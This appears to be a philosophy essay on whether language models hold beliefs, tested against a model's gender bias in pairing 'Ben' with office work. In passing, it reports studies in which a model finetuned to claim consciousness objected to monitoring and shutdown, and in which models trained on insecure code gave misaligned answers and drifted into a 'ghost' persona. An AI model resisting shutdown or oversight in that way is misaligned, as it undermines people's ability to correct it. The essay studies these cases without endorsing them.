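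Such a sceptic can accept that language models have what David Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not the belief is genuine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Using the term, people can discuss whether a coding agent takes itself to be writing for Windows or Linux without first settling whether it has a mind. Quasi-belief is broader than belief\*, which sets aside only consciousness.

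Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks quasi-attitudes are too easy to have. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions, and one could say that it quasi-desired to know more about those people. Congdon feels that the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model isn't just one of degree. An interpretivist can reply that attributing this desire to ELIZA doesn't improve our predictions, since we can already predict every reply from its few rules, and it never based a decision on what people told it. But this reply won't satisfy Congdon, because it makes the difference depend on how much an attribution helps us predict, which is still a matter of degree.

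Some philosophers go further than Chalmers. According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that a language model literally answers our questions, and that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions. If we accept this for GPT-4, its reply that women manage as well as men is an answer. Taken at face value, that reply is evidence that GPT-4 believes in equality, and we would need a reason to treat the pairing of Ben with the office as better evidence of what it believes.

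### Truth as the standard of correctness

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective even if it is useful, for instance by making you more confident in the kitchen. Imagining that you are the head chef is not a mistake just because you aren't.

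They apply this to language models in four steps:

1. A state is a belief only if it is defective whenever it is false.
2. The internal states of a model that has only been through pretraining are there to help it predict text.
3. Such a state is defective if it leads to bad predictions, and falsehood alone doesn't make it defective.
4. So a model that has only been through pretraining generally has no beliefs.

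The argument applies even if the model has built a detailed picture of the world. Tracking truth may help a model predict text, as Levinstein and Herrmann suggested. But if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the model would be working as intended if it used that picture.

They allow three ways for a model's states to acquire the right standard. Post-training can reward true answers, a camera or other sensor can make the states responsive to what is there, or developers can train the model on text they selected for being true. Models of these kinds "might well have beliefs". Chat models usually go through post-training that rewards true answers, so the argument doesn't rule out beliefs in GPT-4.

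The third way has a strange consequence, because Hofweber and colleagues say that it isn't enough for the training text to be true by accident. If two companies trained identical models on the same encyclopedia, one because it was accurate and the other because it was cheap, the models would have the same weights and give the same answers, but only the first would be a candidate for having beliefs. Most dispositionalists and interpretivists would find this hard to accept. Someone who thinks that a state's function depends on its history would be less troubled, since on that view a heart is for pumping blood only because of how hearts came about.

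The people who compare replies in post-training must rely on their own view of what is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they also reward politeness and helpfulness. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that selection for factual accuracy at this stage can still give a model's states the function of representing the world. That seems right, since human learning also depends on teachers who make mistakes. But a reply can also win approval for being inoffensive, and the state behind it would then have a standard other than accuracy.

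For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure how strong each one is. We ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, $as(p)$, and every way of disagreeing, $ds(p)$. The model's degree of belief is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

This measure leaves out refusals and other evasive replies. Suppose a model is asked whether men make better managers, and it agrees with probability 0.02, disagrees with probability 0.38, and otherwise avoids the question. Its degree of belief is 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. That figure would be the same whether the model chose Ben for the management workshop half the time or every time, because the measure uses only direct answers. Smolin and Wilder found that direct answers predict decisions well in capable models, but they didn't test topics where post-training discourages a particular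 answer.

### The verdicts on Ben and the office

To apply the accounts to the pairing, we need a claim that GPT-4 might believe, and the obvious one is "Men make better managers than women." The table shows what the first three accounts imply about three imaginary models, leaving aside the question of truth as a standard. For dispositionalism, it uses belief\*, so that consciousness doesn't decide every case.

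| The model | Dispositionalist | Representationalist | Interpretivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that men manage better and acts on it everywhere, but no inner state represents the claim | Belief\* | No belief | Belief |
| Denies the claim, but an inner state that represents it drives its hiring advice and profit forecasts | In between | Probably a belief | A belief, if this predicts more than rival explanations do |
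| Denies the claim, and favours Ben only when it has to match words or choose between two people | No belief\* | Probably an association | Knowledge of a stereotype |

On the evidence so far, GPT-4 resembles the third model more than the others. It rejects blunt statements about women managers, so it fails the first and third conditions for a belief\* that men are better at the job. It comes closer to a belief\* in equality, but its tendency to give Ben the management workshop counts against that. Schwitzgebel could reasonably say that GPT-4 is in between believing and not believing in equality, without saying that it believes men are better managers.

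An interpretivist has to compare whole explanations. One explanation is that GPT-4 believes men are better managers and wants to hide it. This predicts the denials, but a model that wanted to hide its view would have no reason to reveal it in a transparent word puzzle. Another is that GPT-4 knows the stereotype, has no view against women and wants to complete the puzzle as the user seems to intend. This predicts the denials and the pairing, and would also explain why the bias was weaker in decisions than in the word tests. It doesn't fully explain why any bias remained in the decisions.

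Smolin and Wilder's method could help choose between these explanations. Researchers could write 500 descriptions of managers, give each manager a man's name in some prompts and a woman's in others, and ask the model how likely the team is to meet its targets. They would also have the model bet on the result, make promotion decisions and complete a word-matching task. If changing a man's name to a woman's lowered one underlying degree of belief, and that number predicted all the other answers, the model would be acting as if it believed women were worse managers. If the name affected only the word-matching, the researchers would need a second number to predict it, and the pairing would have little to do with what the model expects of managers. Smolin and Wilder found no detectable improvement when they added a second dimension to their own model, but the cases they used gave little reason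 to expect stated and unstated attitudes to differ.

A representationalist can't settle the question from a model's answers alone. GPT-4's internals aren't public, but researchers could try Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella test on an open model, using the claim about managers. If shifting the model's representation of that claim towards "false" removed the preference for Ben in the workshop task, the representation would be helping to produce the preference. If the preference didn't change, the model might still represent the claim, but as something people say.

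Hofweber's argument raises a problem that none of these experiments can resolve. People who rate replies may well have rewarded true answers about Paris and fair-minded answers about women, but probably no one ever rewarded or penalised the pairing of Ben with "career" for its truth. If each state gets its standard of correctness from its own history, the fact about Paris could be a belief while the pairing isn't. If truthfulness is instead a standard for the whole model, the pairing could be a false belief that post-training failed to correct. The human case favours the second reading. Solomon grew up thinking that women can't reason abstractly, and he may never have been rewarded for the accuracy of that view, but it is still a belief, and it is defective because it's false.

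## Where criteria from human psychology fail for neural networks

Psychologists and philosophers rely on facts about a person when they decide whether one of that person's attitudes is a belief, an alief or something else. Solomon, for example, has one memory, and he is still the same person if he contradicts himself next week. He can also tell us what he thinks of women's abilities, and we can time his reactions. Some of these facts have no counterpart in a language model, and we can learn much less from the others about a model than we could about Solomon.

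### Speed

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) times people's responses because people need time to control their reactions. Frank can correct an unwelcome first reaction if he has a few seconds, so a difference that shows up in under a second probably comes from an automatic process that he didn't choose and would find hard to stop.

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token, whether the token is "pepper" after "salt" or the last digit of a long sum. If one pass counts as automatic, every token the model writes is automatic, so we can't use automaticity to distinguish prejudice from arithmetic.

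Instead of speed, Andric uses the probability that a model puts a word in one category or the other. This measures how strong a link is, but not whether the model could override it. A probability of 0.99 for "Ben" might come from an association the model can't override or from a sensible reading of the instructions. Confidence is a closer substitute for speed, since Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models were less confident about the reasoning problems that took people longer. But a problem can be hard without triggering an automatic reaction.

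The order of events within a single pass may be more useful. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews experiments that steer a model towards a different personality. Steering works in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. Researchers could similarly look for the layer where office words begin to favour "Ben" and the layer where an instruction to ignore gender begins to counteract this. If the instruction took effect too late to matter, the association would resemble an automatic reaction. The comparison would still leave out effort, because people control their reactions less well when tired or distracted, and a model doesn't get tired.

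### Feeling and readiness to move

A racing heart or a tensed leg can reveal that the Skywalk visitor is reacting to the drop even if he says he is calm. Gendler's definition of alief includes both the feeling and the readiness to move, but a text-only model has no body to show either. Researchers have found internal states in models that serve some of the same functions as these bodily responses.

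Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that tracks which tasks the model prefers. When the model acts as its default assistant, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model takes on an evil character, activation for the phishing email becomes high. This looks like an evaluation, but it is possible to rank things accurately without enjoying them, as a wine merchant who no longer enjoys wine can still do with bottles.

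A better counterpart to the readied movement comes from an experiment on rhyme. Given a poem's first line ending in "grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. So a model can prepare an output several words ahead, which is more specific than a raised probability for the next token. But the prepared word helps with the task, while the visitor's muscles work against what he is trying to do. To find something like a flinch, we would need an output that the model prepares and then doesn't produce. For example, a representation of "Ben" might become active when the management workshop is mentioned, even though the model goes on to choose Julia for her experience.

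### What a model says about itself

We usually trust people's sincere statements about what they think because those thoughts normally cause the statements. In a chat model, post-training acts on such statements directly. Chua and colleagues finetuned a model on 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the model then also objected to monitoring and shutdown, and said that it wanted autonomy. This finetuning is unlikely to have made the model conscious. If it didn't, the model's reports changed without any change in what they described.

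People also learn what to say, as when children learn to thank their grandparents for presents they dislike. But a child has her own reaction to the present, which she can tell a friend about later, and we can't assume that a model has a reaction of its own apart from its trained answer.

We could instead check whether a model's reports match its behaviour when nobody has trained the reports. Betley found such a case by accident when he asked a model finetuned on insecure code about its alignment (how well its aims fit human values), and it said it was misaligned. In the follow-up study, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to half of the test questions, while models trained on secure code gave none.

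So a model can describe itself accurately even if nobody trained it to, but an accurate description isn't necessarily sincere. Training on insecure code seems to have pushed the model towards an evil character, which would both give harmful advice and describe itself as bad. The description could therefore match the behaviour without the model having introspected.

The corresponding experiment for GPT-4's denials would be to finetune an open model on hiring decisions that favour men, with no general statements about women in the training data. If the model then selected mostly men but still generated statements that women manage equally well, those statements would be poor evidence of what guides its choices.

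### Conscious access

Even in people, a lack of conscious access is an unreliable sign of an implicit attitude. Spaulding (2021), in *Beliefs and biases*, notes that people's reports come closer to their scores on indirect tests when they are told that researchers can detect false answers, or when they are asked to predict their own biases. This suggests that people are at least indirectly aware of their implicit attitudes.

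We don't know that a language model has any conscious states to contrast with unconscious ones. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Many theories of consciousness require feedback loops, or a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of the mind, and the standard model design lacks both. If nothing in GPT-4 is conscious, calling its pairing of Ben with the office unconscious doesn't distinguish that pairing from its knowledge that Paris is in France.

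We can still test whether a model's reports draw on information about its own tendencies. A researcher could ask a model to predict how it will divide office words between Julia and Ben, then compare the prediction with the result in a new conversation. A correct prediction wouldn't be enough to show such access, because the model may have read about bias in language models. A better test would use two copies of the model, one of them finetuned to reverse the pairing. If each copy predicted its own choices better than it predicted the other's, it would have some access to its own tendencies. This wouldn't settle whether the state is conscious, because that access might not involve any experience.

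### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists divide human thought into a fast, associative system and a slow, deliberate one. A reasoning model makes one pass through the same network for each token, whether it answers immediately or writes out steps first. Its slow thinking therefore consists of the same fast steps, even though the two ways of answering seem to fit the psychologists' division.

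The written steps may not even explain the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models can perform better after training on nonsensical steps. A network can also do more than associate even when it doesn't write out any steps. One network trained on simple programs learned to trace chains of variables. If a program sets $a$ to 5, $b$ to $a$ and $c$ to $b$, it can find the value of $c$ by a method that doesn't depend on which letters or numbers are used.

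The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes steps in thought that depend on their particular content, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat", from steps that work for any content, such as inferring $Q$ from $P$ and "if $P$ then $Q$". This distinction doesn't depend on speed, and we can test for the second kind of step by changing the content. A model that learns that the manager signs the contracts and that Julia is the manager should conclude that Julia signs them, and it should reach the matching conclusion if the manager is Ben or has an invented name.

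A failure would still be ambiguous, because there is evidence that models have a general mechanism for syllogisms but that their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid argument has a false conclusion. People likewise accept bad arguments more readily if the conclusion is believable. Shea's distinction also classifies steps in thought rather than the states they connect. For example, only habit connects the two thoughts of Mandelbaum's pub-goer, yet both can be beliefs.

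### Which thing would have the belief?

If Frank tells his boss that women make good managers and tells a friend the next day that they don't, he has contradicted himself. If his twin brother is the one who tells the friend they don't, the brothers just disagree. Contradictory answers in two conversations with a model therefore count against belief only if the states behind them belong to the same subject.

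Chalmers looks for the bearer by asking what we talk to when we talk to a language model. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his conditions, it should really process our messages, produce the replies and last through a conversation. It should also be a single system whose beliefs and desires are coherent and are the ones it appears to have.

He gives three reasons why the model itself, as defined by its design and weights, doesn't qualify. It is an abstract function that could exist without anyone running it, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. We can avoid the abstractness by talking only about models that are running. The incoherence is harder to avoid, but anyone who uses contradictions between conversations to argue that the weights aren't the bearer can't also use them to argue that the true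 bearer lacks beliefs.

The hardware is a poor candidate too. A company may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He compares this with the TV series *Severance*, whose characters have one set of memories at work and another at home. We wouldn't call such a person a hypocrite just because their work self and home self disagreed.

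Chalmers thinks this entity can survive a change of model mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model receives only the text. If the change came after "His hunger", the first model's plan to end the line on "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might end it on "habit" instead.

Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass with the next, and that this is too little for a continuing mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores information about each token and uses it in later passes. When Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token, it uses $8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$ stored signals, each made of 128 numbers.

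That figure alone isn't enough to answer Birch. When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually rebuilds the stored states almost identically from the transcript, so little besides the text and the weights needs to survive. But while the stored states exist, they affect what the model writes, as the planned rhyme shows. That seems enough for a belief that lasts as long as the conversation, even if it is a weak basis for personhood.

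### The character as bearer

Murray Shanahan and others have described a language model as a simulator that can play a huge range of characters. On this view, the model isn't an individual with a point of view, and its characters may come and go too quickly to count as individuals either. Shanahan has also suggested that what "I" refers to in a model's replies may vary with context. If so, GPT-4's replies may not show what any single believer thinks, just as a performance of *Othello* doesn't show what the theatre company believes.

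Beckmann and Butlin reply that some characters are more stable than this suggests. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and compared the resulting activations. In Gemma, only four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The main dimension in all three models ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual assistant, to ghost and demon. Qwen, another of the models, drifted from the assistant end during a long conversation about its own experience and began generating claims that it was conscious. The researchers stopped these claims by holding its activations near the assistant end.

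In a small experiment of their own, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen a conversation of this kind, then shifted the information stored from its earlier replies towards the assistant without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without this change and a language model all ten times with it. The character therefore depends on the stored states as well as the words, which is further evidence against Birch. Beckmann and Butlin call these results preliminary, and the study of roles covered only fairly small models.

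If a character is the bearer, we can count a separate character in each conversation or treat the assistant as the same individual across conversations, and this choice changes which conflicts matter.

| Bearer | Denies the stereotype in one conversation and pairs Ben with the office in another | Begins one conversation as the assistant and ends it as a "ghost" |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One bearer in conflict | One bearer in conflict |
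| One conversation | Two bearers | One bearer that changes |
| A character within one conversation | Two bearers | Two bearers |
| A character across conversations | One bearer in conflict, if the assistant gave both answers | Two bearers |

The right-hand column is a problem for the view that the bearer is a character. After an accident drove an iron rod through Phineas Gage's brain, people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think of him as the same man with a changed personality. He kept his memories, and the "ghost" can likewise use everything the model stored while it was the assistant. This is a reason to treat the conversation as the bearer. On the other hand, beliefs and values are more coherent within a character than across a conversation that switches characters.

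Some roles are too shallow to raise the problem. In work that Beckmann and Butlin cite, models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin mostly kept their usual representations of what is true, whereas training on narrow harmful tasks changed those representations more broadly.

Treating each conversation as a separate bearer removes fewer contradictions than the table suggests, because new conversations with the same model and instructions start from the same state. If we ask one copy whether women manage as well as men and ask another to assign the workshops, the answers reveal two dispositions of that starting state. We can't do this with Frank, because his answer to one question may affect his answer to the next. So we can't dismiss Bai's results just because GPT-4 gave its denials and its pairings in different conversations. Treating conversations as separate bearers is easier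 to defend once they have diverged. If only one user has pasted in the flyer for the farmers' market, "Sunday" in that conversation doesn't contradict "Friday" in another.

Congdon thinks the search for the physical location of the thing we talk to fails. For some learned associations, we may not need a single answer. The role-play conversations of Lampinen and colleagues left Gemma's representations of general facts largely unchanged. If a model treats Paris as being in France whatever character it plays, we lose little by attributing the belief to the model as a whole. A claim that it represents as true only while playing a god belongs at most to that character. To find out whether the association between Ben and the office belongs to the whole model or only to some characters, we would repeat the tests with many characters and see with which ones it disappears.

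### Criteria that are too strict or too loose

We can drop reaction time as a criterion without making belief any easier to attribute to models, because speed was only a way of detecting automatic processes, not a requirement for belief. Dropping the requirement that a belief respond to evidence would be a much bigger change, because that requirement is part of many accounts of what a belief is.

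Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) warn in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* against setting such requirements too high, arguing that stricter definitions exclude many beliefs that people hold. Sensitivity to new information and logical consistency come in degrees, and much of what people sincerely say would fail a demanding test of either. Spaulding gives the example of a parent's belief that her children are the cleverest and sweetest around, which she may keep despite a good deal of evidence against it. Stammers similarly argues that some beliefs respond less well to evidence than some implicit attitudes do.

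This is a good reason not to demand perfection on any one criterion, but it doesn't show that a state can fail most of them and still be a belief. The proud parent resists evidence against her opinion, but she still holds it the next day, draws conclusions from it and chooses a school based on it. If a model's association disappeared when the wording changed, supported no conclusions and didn't change in response to evidence, her case would give us no reason to call it a belief.

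A criterion for belief can also be too loose. Hase and colleagues mention Daniel Dennett's view that even a thermostat has beliefs, if a belief is just an informational state separate from any motive. By that standard GPT-4 obviously has beliefs, but we learn almost nothing about it by saying so. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism leads us to attribute mental states to artificial systems too freely. Using the terms belief\* and quasi-belief avoids misleading readers about what the evidence shows. Congdon objects that these terms only postpone the question, because we must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief.

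One safeguard is to try the criteria on easier cases and settle them before testing the model. A criterion is probably too strict if it excludes the parent's opinion of her children, and probably too loose if it admits the thermostat or the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge list. Defenders of some accounts of belief will reject one of these verdicts, but they will at least have to say so before they see how the model performs.

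### Setting aside the question of belief

Spaulding thinks philosophers should study the stability of implicit biases and their sensitivity to evidence directly, starting with what information a bias contains. Philosophers have instead debated whether biases are beliefs. Since a bias has only some features of belief, they can either invent another category for it, such as alief or patchy endorsement, or stretch the concept of belief to cover it. Inventing a category assumes that we already know which evidence the bias ought to respond to. Stretching the concept weakens the links with rationality and action that made it useful to call the bias a belief.

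Suppose someone says that pit bulls are dangerous, but means only those whose owners have abused them and trained them to fight. If he is relaxed around pit bull puppies, his view may look unstable to people who don't know what he meant, but the puppies aren't a counterexample to it. Similarly, an association between women and family could contain at least three kinds of information, which call for different evidence.

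| Information in the association | What it amounts to | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Family springs to mind when you think of women | No particular evidence; slight changes of context are enough |
| Statistics | Most women are family-oriented, or women make up a large share of family-oriented people | Figures showing otherwise |
| Causes and explanations | Being family-oriented explains other things about women | Evidence that it doesn't explain them |

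In one study that Spaulding cites, people showed a weaker negative association with Black faces when the background was a church interior than when it was a street corner. The association could be unstable, or people could hold a stable set of assumptions about different groups of people. We can't tell which from an Implicit Association Test (IAT) score alone.

A language model suits this approach unusually well because researchers can run the same test thousands of times and change one sentence. They could tell a model that 70 per cent of the managers at a company are women, then ask it to guess which of two employees manages a team there. If the pairing of Ben with the office is statistical, the information should reverse the guess for that company and leave guesses about other companies roughly unchanged. If the model assumes that men manage better because of their temperament, its guess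 should change more in response to evidence that temperament makes no difference to how teams perform. If the link is only a matter of salience, mentioning Julia's name just before the question might change the guess as much as either piece of evidence.

The results would help developers choose a remedy even while philosophers disagree about belief. They might also differ between associations, which is easy to miss when every association is called a "bias". Researchers would still have to say whether they were measuring how stable the model's behaviour is within one conversation or across many, but they could measure both without deciding whether the conversation or the model is the subject that holds beliefs.

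The approach can make any state look responsive to evidence if we adjust the content of the claim after every failure. Spaulding describes someone who claims that the 2020 American presidential election was fraudulent and isn't moved by court rulings. Spaulding counts the claim as sensitive to evidence because this person would change her mind if Donald Trump and the news outlets she trusts said that the result was legitimate. To avoid this problem, researchers should write down what they think an association contains, and what ought to change it, before they run the test.

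The question of whether a bias is a belief also comes up again later. Spaulding thinks that biases about statistics or causes could turn out to be beliefs, while merely salient ones are unlikely to. If we never return to this question, we can report that a model's ratings of Julia don't change when her qualifications do, but we can't call this irrational, because that would mean claiming that the state behind the ratings is supposed to fit the evidence. Spaulding mentions that other states, such as desires and emotions, may have rational standards of their own, and nobody has shown which standards apply to a learned association.

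The proposal doesn't tell us whom to hold responsible either. We hold people responsible only for what they do, so to blame a model we would have to identify the bearer, and a conversation that favoured Ben may have ended before anyone noticed. Stability does matter when we judge the people who build and sell the model. If a hiring tool marks Julia down however the task is worded, ordinary testing would have revealed it, and the company has little excuse for not knowing.
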